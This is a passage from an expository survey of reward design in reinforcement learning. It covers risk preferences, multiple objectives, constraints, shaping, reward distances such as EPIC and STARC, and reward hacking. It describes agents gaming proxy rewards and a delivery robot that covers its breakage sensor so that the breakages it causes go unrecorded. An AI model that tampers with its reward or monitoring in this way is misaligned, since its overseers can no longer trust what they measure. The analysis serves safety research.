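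The best policy can also change partway through. Once the first reward has arrived, nothing is uncertain any more, and if that reward was 1, the agent can get a guaranteed 2 by choosing 1 again. The policy that was best at the start is then no longer best, so this goal has no optimal policy in the sense of Colaço Carr and colleagues. The goal is odd in any case, because always choosing 1 gives at least as much reward as the opposite policy whichever way the coin falls, and the penalty leads the agent to give up the extra reward.

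Economists usually model caution with a utility function that rises more and more slowly as the return grows, such as the square root. Skalse and Abate give the example of someone who prefers a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. The square root produces this preference, since √5 is about 2.24 and half of √11 is about 1.66. This goal satisfies independence, so a history-based reward can express it. The first 5 units earn a reward of 2.24, and the next 5 earn only √10 − √5, or about 0.93. The reward for a step therefore depends on the running total, which is the only information about the past that the state needs to contain.

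Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward on the original states can express an increasing function of the return only if the function multiplies the return by a constant and adds a constant, so it cannot express caution about risk. Their proof assumes a fixed discount factor. Without that assumption, a popular utility function, the exponential, can be an exception. Take 1 − 2⁻ᴳ as the utility of an undiscounted return G. A step with a reward of 1, followed by a future with utility u, has a total utility of ½ + ½u. This is the recursion for a Markov reward of ½ and a discount of ½ for that step. Exponential caution therefore needs no memory if rewards are never negative and the discount may vary with the step.

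### Objectives with different discount rates

Combining objectives can create a need for memory even if none of them needs it alone. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives the example of an agent that either works or plays each day. Play gives a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, so tomorrow's play counts half as much as today's. Work gives a reward of 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted totals.

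| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Play for ever | 1.00 |
| Work for ever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work for ever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work for ever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same numbers, so it plays again and puts off work another day. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

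Pitis proves that no choice of weights avoids this in general. He assumes that each objective and the combined goal satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, and that the combined goal is indifferent whenever every objective is. The combined value is then a weighted sum, V = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂, by a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi. Pitis also requires that tomorrow's actions be ranked the same way today as they will be tomorrow. With a Markov reward, putting the same step in front of any two futures must then multiply the difference in their V by the same factor γ. If the futures differ only in V₁, γ must equal the first objective's discount factor, γ₁. If they differ only in V₂, it must equal γ₂. No γ can do both if the objectives discount at different rates.

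The solution is to let the weights change over time. After the first day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. On the second day, working for ever is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, and one more day of play followed by work is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68. The agent therefore goes to work as planned. This adds one number per objective to the state, which is far less than a full history.

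This makes the agent consistent, but its preferences on the first day then determine all its later choices. After ten days, the weight of play relative to work is (0.5/0.9)¹⁰, or about 0.003. That may suit a procrastinator who wants to stick to a resolution, but it is harder to defend if the objectives belong to different people, or if later generations have to live with the weights. Pitis suggests a compromise in which the weights drift back towards their starting values, so that earlier priorities fade. How fast they should fade is a question of fairness that designers can't answer by adding to the state.

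### Weighted sums and their critics

In *Reward is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that maximising reward can account for intelligence and all its associated abilities. In their example, an agent that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects may learn about tides, invent tools or build a corporation to get more pebbles. They accepted that an agent may have several objectives, but held that a single number "can represent weighted combinations of objectives" and that methods for a single reward are more general than specialised ones. A weighted sum of Markov rewards is itself a Markov reward if all the objectives have the same discount rate.

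*Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) is a reply to that paper, and Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley have summarised its argument. They see the pebble collector as a warning, because an agent that pursues one simple objective without limit is a standard example of dangerous AI. They argue that an agent should also weigh safety, law and social norms, and that a weighted sum may be unable to produce the best compromise between such objectives.

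This can happen with three policies for the delivery robot. The express policy scores 10 for speed and 0 for care, the careful policy scores 0 for speed and 10 for care, and the balanced policy scores 4 for each. If w is the weight on speed and 1 − w the weight on care, their weighted totals are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two totals is always at least 5, so no weights select the balanced policy. Other rules do select it, as the table shows for policies with and without coin flips.

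| Rule for combining the averages | Best of the three policies | Best if the robot may also mix them by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | Express or careful | Any mixture of express and careful |
| Raise the lower score | Balanced | Half express, half careful: (5, 5) |
| Reach 3 on as many scores as possible | Balanced | Balanced, or any mixture that reaches 3 on both |
| Reach 3 for care, then maximise speed | Balanced | 70 per cent express, 30 per cent careful: (7, 3) |
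| Put speed first, and use care to break ties | Express | Express |

Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward cannot express any of the last four rules, except when one objective makes the others irrelevant or the thresholds make no difference. They also prove that if any Markov reward expresses a combination of objectives, then some weighted sum of the original rewards does too, so using a more complex formula over the same states does not make more combinations expressible.

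Whether a reward can express the manager's goal depends on whether she cares about each run or about long-run averages. Using the express policy in half the runs and the careful policy in the other half averages (5, 5), but every run scores 0 on either speed or care. If she wants both in every run, she should average the lower score from each run. The balanced policy then gets 4, and every mixture of the other two gets 0. This is an ordinary expected utility, so a history-based reward can express it, and the state needs only two running totals. If she cares about the lower of the two long-run averages, her ranking violates independence, and no reward of any kind can express it.

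Vamplew and colleagues accept that a single reward can handle a threshold within a run, but object that something outside the agent must then keep the totals and withhold all reward until the end. They are right that something outside the agent must keep the totals, but the reward doesn't have to wait until the end. If the reward at each step equals the change in utility, it can give the robot credit when it reaches the threshold and subtract that credit if it later falls below.

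In their work on avoiding side effects, Vamplew and colleagues also found some problems where an agent with a single reward was much harder to tune for safe behavior than one with several. An agent with a single reward also has to learn again when people change their priorities, whereas one that tracks speed and care separately can reweigh them at once. This seems to be the best reason to keep objectives separate, and it applies even when a weighted sum would express today's priorities perfectly. Vamplew and colleagues concede that their approach takes more computation and that its algorithms are less mature. They also recall Sutton telling them in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

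### A constraint on the average

Engineers often state safety requirements as constraints, such as maximising deliveries while keeping the average safety margin at 0 or above. Suppose three plans have the following values and margins:

A = (1, 0), B = (3, −1), C = (0, 1).

A meets the constraint and B does not, so A is better than B. Mixing each with C by a fair coin flip gives (0.5, 0.5) for A and (1.5, 0) for B. Both mixtures meet the constraint, so the one with B is better because it has the higher value. The preference has reversed, so the goal violates independence, and neither a Markov reward nor a history-based reward can express it.

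The standard workaround is to add the margin, multiplied by a weight λ, to the value. Plans A, B and C then score 1, 3 − λ and λ. The best lottery that meets the constraint is a coin flip between B and C. At λ = 1.5 the coin flip scores 1.5, which is higher than A's score of 1 but the same as B alone or C alone. At any other weight, either B or C alone scores higher than the coin flip. No weight therefore makes the coin flip the only optimum, and an agent trained on the weighted sum may choose B, which always breaks the constraint.

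Shakerinava and colleagues list two related oddities of constrained problems. The best policy may have to randomise, as it does here, and the best policy that depends only on the current state may change with the starting point. Bowling and colleagues discuss an airport taxi that must balance safety, timeliness and energy use, and conclude that constrained problems do not always fit their notion of a goal.

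A vector of value and margin, together with the rule about the average, describes the constraint exactly. The manager should first check that she means an average. With half B and half C, half the runs have a negative margin, and the other half make up for it. That is reasonable for a monthly energy budget. But if the margin is the distance to the nearest visitor, extra distance in one run does not undo a collision in another. She would do better to judge each run by its own margin, and then a history-based reward can penalise every violation.

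### Strict priority

A penalty for each violation can still be outweighed by other rewards, as the −10 for breakages could. A larger penalty reduces how much risk the robot may take for speed, but never to zero. Someone who would accept no additional risk for speed has a lexicographic goal, in which risk comes first and speed only breaks ties.

No real-valued function can represent such a goal over all lotteries. Each level of risk would need its own interval on the number line, every interval contains a fraction, and there are fewer fractions than levels of risk. This argument, usually credited to the economist Gérard Debreu, needs a continuum of risks, and a defender of rewards can reply that a robot has only finitely many plans. Suppose any two different risks are at least 0.01 apart, and any two values are at most 2 apart. Let the reward be the value minus W times the risk, with W above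 200. The difference in risk then gives the safer of two plans an advantage of more than 2, which outweighs any difference in value. In general, it is enough for W to exceed the largest difference in value divided by the smallest nonzero difference in risk.

The reply holds for a fixed list of plans, but choosing between plans at random can make the differences in risk arbitrarily small. Suppose a slow plan and a fast plan both have no risk, and a third plan is fast with a risk of 0.01. A robot that takes the third plan once in a thousand runs, and the safe fast plan otherwise, has a risk of 0.00001. With W = 201, it scores about 1.998, ahead of the safe slow plan's 1, but a strict priority for safety would rank it below the slow plan. The safe fast plan still comes first under both rankings. A large weight therefore identifies the best policy in a finite problem but misranks some of the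 others.

The weight W also depends on the building, so an engineer who does not know the building cannot choose W in advance. If two routes differ in risk by one in a million, for example, W must exceed two million. Abel and colleagues prove something similar for sets of acceptable policies. A task can have a suitable Markov reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them.

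Shakerinava and colleagues therefore start from preferences that do not refer to an environment. They build on a theorem Melvin Hausner published in 1954, which shows that preferences satisfying completeness, transitivity and independence can always be represented by lists of numbers, even if they violate continuity. The lists are averaged by probability, like ordinary utilities, and then compared by their first numbers, with each later number used only if the earlier ones tie.

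Hausner's theorem does not limit the length of the lists. To get two numbers, Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom called Safety First, which introduces one outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe one. The first number is the negative of the probability of that outcome. The second is the expected utility, with unsafe runs counted as 0. Unlike the unacceptable-risk goal of Colaço Carr and colleagues, this ranking places the faster of two equally risky plans higher, so it satisfies independence.

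If past events do not affect how futures compare, the two numbers can be calculated step by step. Let (−q, v) be the pair for what follows a step, where q is the risk. A step that neither ends the run nor causes the bad outcome, with a reward of r and a multiplier of γ, turns this pair into

(−q, (1 − q)r + γv).

With r = 2, γ = 1 and a future of (−0.1, 5), the result is (−0.1, 6.8). The step adds 1.8 instead of 2 because one run in ten will end in a collision, and in this framework a collision cancels any reward the robot earned before it. All unsafe runs also count as equally bad, whether the robot bruises a visitor's ankle or pushes someone down the stairs. Grading accidents by severity would require a longer list of numbers, or a trade-off within the first number.

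Shakerinava and colleagues prove that lexicographic problems, like ordinary ones, have a deterministic policy that looks only at the current state and is optimal from every starting point. Constrained problems may have no such policy. The proof assumes that every position in the list discounts the future, and the formula above does not discount risk, so the theorem does not directly cover the safety case. For runs of fixed length, the ordinal theorem of Colaço Carr and colleagues guarantees an optimal policy in that case if the policy may use the history, because a lexicographic ranking is total, transitive and consistent.

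In this case the vector does something that no single reward can do, with or without memory. It is less clear whether managers need it. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that goals without any trade-off may be uncommon in practice. Two routes in a real building almost never carry exactly the same risk, so speed would hardly ever affect the choice. The manager might decide to ignore differences in risk below 0.1 percentage points, but that can make her preferences circular. If three plans have risks of 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26 per cent, and each riskier plan is faster, she prefers the second to the first and the third to the second. But she also prefers the first to the third, because their risks differ by 0.16 points. She can avoid this circle by comparing every plan with the lowest achievable risk, but that turns her priority into a constraint, with the drawbacks that constraints have.

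### Values that resist comparison

The head teacher who cannot rank a just response against a merciful one has incomplete preferences. More memory would not complete them, and a lexicographic list could not represent them, because it ranks every pair of options.

A vector can represent her position if the rule for comparing vectors leaves some pairs unranked. We can score each response for justice and mercy, and call one better only if it is at least as good on both counts and better on one. The just response might score (5, 1) and the merciful one (1, 5), so neither is better. Slightly improving the merciful response, to (1, 5.1), still leaves the pair unranked, as incomparability requires.

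This rule leaves too many pairs unranked when she applies it to the raw scores. It cannot rank (100, 0.9) against (1, 1), although a head teacher would hardly hesitate. She could instead list the weightings she finds defensible, such as counting mercy for anything between half and twice as much as justice, and call one response better if it scores higher under all of them. By this test (100, 0.9) easily beats (1, 1). The original pair remains unranked, because (5, 1) beats (1, 5) by 5.5 to 3.5 at the lower weight and loses by 7 to 11 at the higher one.

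Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, apply this idea to agents that learn from people's comparisons. A common practice is to discard a pair when a person cannot choose. They point out that Aumann thought forcing a choice in such a case violates the person's rationality, and that von Neumann and Morgenstern had doubts about completeness. In Drago and colleagues' model, a person who compares two trajectories can prefer either one, judge them equally good or declare them incomparable.

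The model gives each answer a score and turns the scores into probabilities. The score for preferring a trajectory grows with its total advantage over all objectives. The score for "incomparable" grows with the spread of the advantages, which is large when one trajectory is better on speed and the other on safety. For example, with two objectives, a sensitivity to conflict of 1 and a fixed score of 1 for "equally good", the person prefers the first trajectory with a probability of about 84 per cent if it is ahead by 3 on both objectives. If it is ahead by 3 on one and behind by 3 on the other, the answer is "incomparable" about 94 per cent of the time. The learner can therefore use "incomparable" answers, which other methods discard, to find where the objectives conflict.

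The extra information makes learning harder. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, the fitting problem is not convex for any model that behaves sensibly in extreme cases, so a standard method may stop at a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall. The designer must also know the number of objectives beforehand.

Training with a vector reward usually produces a set of policies that no other policy improves on in every respect, rather than a single best one. Someone has to choose among them before the robot moves or the school sends its letter. With a single reward, weights that the head teacher never endorsed would have determined the choice in advance. With a vector, she can see the remaining options and decide for herself. This helps if she has time, but it is of little use for a robot that must act within a tenth of a second.

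## What a reward must preserve to count as faithful

A robot that has a tenth of a second to act usually gets a single reward, even if its manager has several concerns. The manager must then decide how closely that reward should match her preferences. The strictest standard is that it rank every pair of lotteries as she does. A weaker one is that it agree with her ranking of the policies the robot might follow in its building. The weakest is that the policy with the highest expected return be the one she would have chosen.

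Colaço Carr and colleagues use the strictest standard, under which a reward expresses a preference relation only if its expected total ranks every pair of lotteries as the relation does, including lotteries that no policy could produce in the manager's building. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues use a standard that depends on the reward's purpose. Two rewards are interchangeable for a purpose if an engineer would compute the same result from either. An engineer who needs only an optimal policy can use any reward that has the same optimal policies as the true one.

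### Why the right best policy is not enough

Suppose the manager values the main corridor policy at 10, the back corridor at 9, and a shortcut through a crowded workshop at 0. A reward function also gives the main corridor 10, but it gives the back corridor 0 and the shortcut 9. Both rank the main corridor first, so if training always finds the best policy, the robot does what she wants.

Training often fails to find the top policy. Say it finds the top policy eight times in ten and the runner-up otherwise. With her own values as the reward, the average result is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 9 = 9.8. With the other reward, the runner-up is the workshop, and the average result by her values is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The average reward in the training log is 9.8 either way, so she can't tell from the log that the second result is worse.

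A learned reward can also produce the right behaviour in one environment and the wrong behaviour when that environment changes. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes a user who ranks three states A > B > C and an agent whose learned reward ranks them A > C > B. The agent goes to A, so its reward looks correct. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's least favourite. Evaluating a reward by training an agent on it and watching what the agent does can therefore miss errors in the reward. It can also lead evaluators to reject a good reward when the training procedure was at fault.

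The definition of optimality in Colaço Carr and colleagues closes part of this gap by requiring an optimal policy to be best from every history that can occur. If the main corridor is sometimes blocked, a reward with the right optimal policies in this sense must make the back corridor the optimal choice when that happens. But the definition doesn't help with a blockage missing from the description of the environment, or with a learner that fails to find an optimal policy.

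### Scaling and constant shifts

Doubling the manager's three numbers or adding the same amount to every return doesn't affect whether a reward is faithful by any of these standards. Preferences over lotteries also don't determine how a return is divided among the steps. If a corridor run has a return of 0.4, a history-based reward could give the robot all of it in the last minute or a little in each minute.

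In their setting, Bowling and colleagues fix the utility of the empty history at 0, and they prove that preferences therefore determine everything about a Markov reward except its scale.

A constant bonus can change the ranking when the robot's behaviour affects how long it collects the bonus, as happened with the earlier 0.2 per minute on the road. That bonus would be harmless if every run lasted an hour and the robot also received it while standing idle, since every return would rise by 12. It would also be harmless in a task that never ends, where, with γ = 0.9, it would add 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2 to the value of every policy.

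### Progress bonuses

A robot that gets no reward until it delivers a parcel may wander for a long time before its first delivery. Engineers therefore add bonuses for progress, a practice called reward shaping. Suppose the robot gets an extra 0.5 for every minute in which it moves closer to the office, and nothing extra for moving away. It can then move forward and back repeatedly. Each two-minute loop adds 0.5 in bonuses and subtracts 0.2 in time penalties, for a net gain of 0.3. However large the delivery reward is, the robot can increase its total by doing another loop first, as long as the run has time left.

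Abel and Ho give a human example, a runner training for the Boston marathon who rewards herself for beating yesterday's time. If she doesn't penalize herself for slower days, she can earn the most reward by improving, slipping back and improving again. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced some well-known bugs in reward shaping to bonuses that reward progress without a matching penalty for retreat.

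Their remedy starts with a potential, a function Φ (phi, unrelated to the performance score φ) that gives a number to every state, such as how near the robot is to the office. A step from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over three steps, from s₀ to s₃, the discounted extras add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)].

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). Only γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀) remains. The same cancellation works for any number of steps T and leaves

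γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

In an endless task with γ below 1 and a bounded potential, the term with γᵀ goes to zero. The other term depends only on the starting state, which the policy doesn't affect. Shaping therefore changes the expected return of every policy by the same amount, which preserves the full ranking of policies.

The formula must include the discount γ to prevent the robot from earning extra reward by moving in a loop. If γ = 0.9 and the robot moves from a state with a potential of 0 to one with a potential of 2 and back, the formula gives 1.8 for going and −2 for returning. The −2 arrives one step later and is discounted to −1.8, so the loop earns nothing. If an engineer leaves out γ and uses Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the robot gets +2 and then −2, and gains 2 − 1.8 = 0.2 from the first loop.

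For runs that end, Skalse and colleagues require a potential of 0 in every state that ends a run. If the potential is 0 in the mail room, 2 halfway and 4 outside the office, and the third step is the handover, which ends the run, then the extras are 1.8, 1.6 and −4. With discounting they come to 1.8 + 1.44 − 3.24 = 0, so the last extra cancels the encouragement the robot received on the way.

Suppose a time limit cuts off every run after three steps, and the engineer forgets to set the potential to 0 at the cut-off. A robot that spends the last step waiting outside the office keeps the leftover term, 0.9³ × 4 = 2.916. Leaving aside the time penalty, a robot that delivers gets 0.81, the discounted value of its +1. Waiting therefore ranks well above delivering. Treating the cut-off as an ending with a potential of 0 removes the 2.916.

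The same rule explains the bonus per minute. Gleave and colleagues note that adding a constant c to the reward at every step is shaping with a potential of c/(γ − 1) in every state. For c = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, that potential is −2. This is allowed in an endless task, but in a task that ends it violates the requirement that the final potential be 0.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows that potential-based bonuses are the only safe ones when nothing is known about the environment. Any other added reward can make a worse policy look best in some environment. Requiring a reward to preserve only the best policy is therefore a loose standard in a single known environment, but it becomes demanding if the reward must meet it in every environment.

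Shaping fails the strictest standard. It lowers the value of a lottery that starts the robot in the mail room by Φ(mail room), and the value of one that starts it in the lobby by Φ(lobby). When these amounts differ, the order of the two lotteries can change. No policy in a given building lets the robot choose between them, but a person who ranks trajectories from different starting points might compare them.

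### Averages that hold in one building

Another change to the reward also preserves the ranking of policies, but only while the building stays the same. Crossing the sill on the ramp breaks the parcel one time in twenty, and each breakage carries a penalty of 10, so the average penalty per crossing is 0.5. The manager could replace the breakage penalty there with a flat penalty of 0.5 for every crossing, and the ramp policy would still have an expected return of 0.95 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.25.

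Then a builder removes the sill. The ramp now returns 0.8 under the original reward, more than the corridor's 0.4. Under the flat charge, it returns 1 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the robot keeps avoiding the ramp even though it is now safe.

Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change S′-redistribution because it moves reward between the possible next states of a step while keeping the average the same. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate proved that, for Markov rewards in a fixed environment with a fixed discount factor, two rewards rank all policies the same way if and only if some combination of positive scaling, potential-based shaping and S′-redistribution turns one into the other.

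| What has to stay the same | Changes to the reward that preserve it |
|---|---|
| The ranking of all lotteries | Multiplying every return by a positive number, or adding a constant to every return |
| The ranking of all policies in one environment | Positive scaling, potential-based shaping, and redistribution among the results of a step |
| The best policy in one environment | Anything that leaves that policy on top |

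### When a higher score means a worse result

A reward that fails these tests may still be good enough to optimise safely. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) compares a true reward with a proxy, the imperfect stand-in that the agent optimises. The two rewards are hackable if, for some two policies, the proxy gives the first a higher expected return and the true reward gives the second a higher one. If no such policies exist, the rewards are unhackable, and increasing the proxy return can never lower the true return. The definition considers every possible pair of policies because nobody can predict which ones training will pass through.

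Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If each room is truly worth 1, a proxy that ignores the kitchen is unhackable as long as the robot's only choice for each room is whether to clean it. The robot may leave the kitchen dirty, but the proxy never ranks a less valuable set of rooms above a more valuable one. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together. A proxy can also ignore some differences in value between rooms. If it assigns 1 to each room, it is unhackable when the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen, which is worth more.

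These proxies work only because the robot has eight possible policies, one for each set of rooms. If the robot can also choose rooms at random, the proxy that ignores the kitchen fails as well. It ranks always cleaning only the attic, which scores 1, above always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic half the time, which scores 0.5. By the true reward, the first policy is still worth 1, but the second is worth 1.5.

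The main theorem generalises this to any environment. If a pair of rewards is unhackable over the set of all policies, then either one of them gives every policy the same value or the two rank all policies identically. A useful proxy therefore cannot be both simpler than the true reward and unhackable over all policies.

The proof is short when a robot may pick one policy at random and stick to it. Suppose the manager's three policies have true values of 10, 9 and 0, and proxy values of 10, 4 and 0. Both rewards rank the policies in the same order. But a gamble with a 50 per cent chance of the best policy and a 50 per cent chance of the worst is worth 5 under both rewards, which is more than the middle policy's proxy value of 4 and less than its true value of 9. The gamble breaks even with the middle policy when the chance of the best policy is 90 per cent under the true reward, but only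 40 per cent under the proxy. For any chance between those figures, the two rewards disagree about whether the gamble is better than the middle policy. To be unhackable, the proxy must have the same break-even points as the true reward, and it then ranks everything as the true reward does.

Skalse and colleagues reach the same conclusion for policies that choose their action from the current state alone. Their proof uses the fact that expected return is a weighted sum of how often each kind of step occurs. The theorem covers any set of policies in which all small adjustments to the action probabilities are possible, so it still applies if the manager considers only policies that are close to the best by the proxy, or only policies that rarely randomise. But for a finite list of policies, an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward always exists, unless all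 the policies take each kind of step equally often.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" concludes that a reward for a narrow task will always be hackable with respect to a person's broader values, and that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. It recommends using such rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting and checking the policy before anyone relies on it.

That advice is sound, but the theorem supports it less strongly than it may seem to, because the definition of hackability covers any disagreement between the two rewards, however small or far-fetched. If the middle policy had a proxy value of 8.9 instead of 4, the pair would still be hackable, but the manager could lose at most 0.1 by trusting the proxy on one of these gambles. The definition also treats the two rewards alike, so a dishwashing robot's proxy counts as hackable if some policy with a low dishwashing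 score would solve climate change, although no robot is likely to find that policy while learning to wash dishes. Skalse and colleagues raise this objection themselves and stress that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the requirement "clearly too restrictive" and proposes another. The paper considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the one a robot follows now. Under its definition, reward hacking occurs when the policy with the highest proxy return has a lower true return than the reference policy. If the robot's present behaviour is worth 6 to the manager, a proxy whose best policy is worth 7 passes, even if another policy would be worth 10.

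*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and proves, under its own assumptions, that the rewards its method produces are not hackable in this sense. Such a guarantee is useful to someone who already has an acceptable robot and wants to avoid making it worse, but it covers only the policy that is optimal under the proxy. The reward with values 10, 0 and 9 would pass, and a learner that missed the optimum would still send the robot through the workshop.

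### Small errors and large losses

The two proxies for the middle policy, 4 and 8.9, can do different amounts of harm, which a yes-or-no definition doesn't show. Regret measures this harm as the true return lost by using one policy instead of a better one.

The average error of a learned reward is a poor guide to regret. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that a test set shows only how accurate a reward is on the kind of data in the set, and that optimising the reward takes the agent away from that data. Suppose the delivery robot's learned reward is correct except that it gives +2 instead of −10 when a parcel falls down the stairwell. If this happens in one of every 10,000 recorded steps, the average error is 12/10,000, or 0.0012. But a robot trained on this reward will seek out the stairwell, because throwing the parcel down it in the first minute earns 1.9 under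 the learned reward, against 0.4 for taking the corridor. The throw's true return is −10.1, so the regret is 10.5. More data from careful robots would hardly help, since they almost never drop anything down the stairs.

Comparing two reward functions number by number is no better. The manager's doubled reward is far from the original by this measure, yet it expresses the same goal. If she instead divides all her numbers by a million, the result is very close to its own negative, which expresses the opposite goal.

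Gleave and colleagues designed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that avoids these mistakes. It first converts each reward into a standard form that cancels out all potential-based shaping. It then computes the correlation ρ (rho) between the two standard forms over a chosen distribution of steps. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling, about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards, and 1 for opposite rewards.

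They prove that a small distance limits the regret between the two rewards' optimal policies, even in environments the engineer hasn't seen:

regret ≤ 16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ),

where D is the distance, ‖R‖ is the size of the true reward, and K reflects how well the chosen steps cover those that the optimal policies take. The guarantee can be very loose. With 32 states, four actions and steps chosen uniformly, K may be as high as 32 × 32 × 4 = 4,096. If γ = 0.95 and ‖R‖ is 1, the limit is about 1.3 million times D. Rewards between −1 and 1 can never produce a regret above 40, so in this worst case the limit rules nothing out unless D is below about 0.00003.

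EPIC ignores how the environment works, so engineers can use it when they don't know where the robot will end up. But *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that EPIC therefore evaluates learned rewards on steps unlike any in their training data, where the rewards are inaccurate. The paper proposes a variant, DARD, which uses knowledge of the environment.

In *STARC*, Skalse and colleagues extend this approach with distances that cancel redistribution as well as shaping, rescale each reward, and then measure how far apart the two are. The distance is 0 exactly when the rewards rank all policies the same way. It also gives upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret. When someone moves from any policy to one that the proxy ranks at least as high, the loss in true reward, as a share of the range from the worst policy to the best, is at most a fixed multiple of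 the distance. For some such move, the loss is at least another fixed multiple of the distance. In the gambling example, the worst loss is 50 per cent of the range for the proxy with a middle value of 4, and 1 per cent for the proxy with 8.9. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also requires both bounds.

"STARC: A General Framework For Quantifying Differences Between Reward Functions" tested 223 ways of measuring distance on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD, 0.856 for the comparable STARC distance and 0.873 for a variant. In a simulated robot arm, sampling noise inflated the estimates, so a reward that differed from the original only by shaping had an estimated distance of about 0.9 instead of 0. The estimates still ranked the rewards correctly, with the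 shaped copy closest to the original, followed by a reward with a second target, a random reward and the exact opposite of the original.

Adding a flat charge for crossing the sill gives a reward at STARC distance 0 from the original while the sill is there, because the two rank all policies alike. EPIC gives them a nonzero distance even then. STARC's result is right for a robot that will stay in the same unchanging building, but EPIC's is safer to rely on for one that may move. Neither distance helps the manager if her goal exists only as preferences, because both require the true reward in numerical form. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that such a reward is rarely available outside benchmarks. The test by Muslimani and colleagues doesn't require one, because it compares a reward with a person's own rankings of trajectories.

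### What the designer observes

In practice, the manager and the robot see different things, although so far we have assumed they share one record of events. Suppose the robot can either set a parcel down gently, which takes six minutes in all, or let it slide off the tray, which takes five. Sliding cracks a cup inside the box one time in five. The robot's camera shows a closed box on a desk either way.

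A reward calculated from the camera gives 0.4 for the gentle method and 0.5 for sliding. The manager, who hears from the recipients, values a slide at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−10) − 0.5 = −1.7. No reward that uses only the robot's record can distinguish a cracked cup from an intact one.

Bowling and colleagues handle this situation with what they call objective goals. The preferences belong to a designer, who has her own stream of observations and may see more than the agent does. Their theorem then applies to her histories instead of the agent's. If her preferences over them satisfy the five axioms, a Markov reward on her observations expresses the goal, and she sends the agent the resulting numbers. In their version she discounts the numbers first, so the agent only has to maximise their sum.

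A delivery robot will sometimes get different rewards for deliveries that look identical to it. It can still learn that sliding parcels off the tray earns less on average. But if it can't remember whether reception has logged its parcel, even a perfectly faithful reward won't help.

### A sensor the robot can cover

A manager who can't hear from every recipient may fit the tray with a jolt sensor and subtract 10 from the robot's reward for every breakage the sensor records. If the sensor is accurate and the robot can't interfere with it, the runs with no recorded breakage are exactly the runs with no breakage. The reward based on recorded breakages then agrees with the reward based on actual breakages on every lottery the robot can produce, so it meets even a strict standard.

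If we add an arm to the robot, it can take a minute to cover the sensor with a cloth. A parcel that breaks while the sensor is covered then counts as delivered.

| Policy | Expected return by recorded breakages | Expected return by actual breakages |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Ramp | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Cover the sensor, then take the ramp | 0.7 | 0.15 |

The new policy ranks first by recorded reward but last by actual reward. The reward function is unchanged and still ranks the corridor and the ramp correctly.

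Researchers call this reward tampering, in which an agent corrupts the process that produces its reward. Skalse and colleagues treat it as a special case of reward hacking, with the recorded reward as the proxy. They add that a reward could in principle forbid all tampering if the state captured its effects. The manager could install a camera that watches the sensor and penalize the robot for touching the sensor. That works if the robot can't also turn the camera to the wall. Each added device must itself be safe from tampering, and whether it is depends on what the robot can do. An engineer who gives the robot a better arm, or a training procedure that finds cleverer plans, therefore has to check the old reward again.

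## Evidence from rewards that people wrote by hand

A simulated car that keeps crashing may have a reward that ranks crashes too high, or a good reward that training has failed to maximise. DeepMind (2020) drew this distinction for agents that exploit loopholes, and blamed the loopholes on a misspecified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm. The two faults are hard to tell apart by watching the car. Calculating returns directly from the reward function is more informative because it shows how the reward ranks outcomes before anyone trains an agent.

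### Driving rewards that rank a crash above staying parked

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, made such calculations for published research on self-driving cars. They reviewed 19 papers, including every paper they could find on reinforcement learning for driving from a leading robotics or machine-learning venue. They examined ten in detail, usually by writing to the authors. Only one of the ten had fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and the conditions that end a run.

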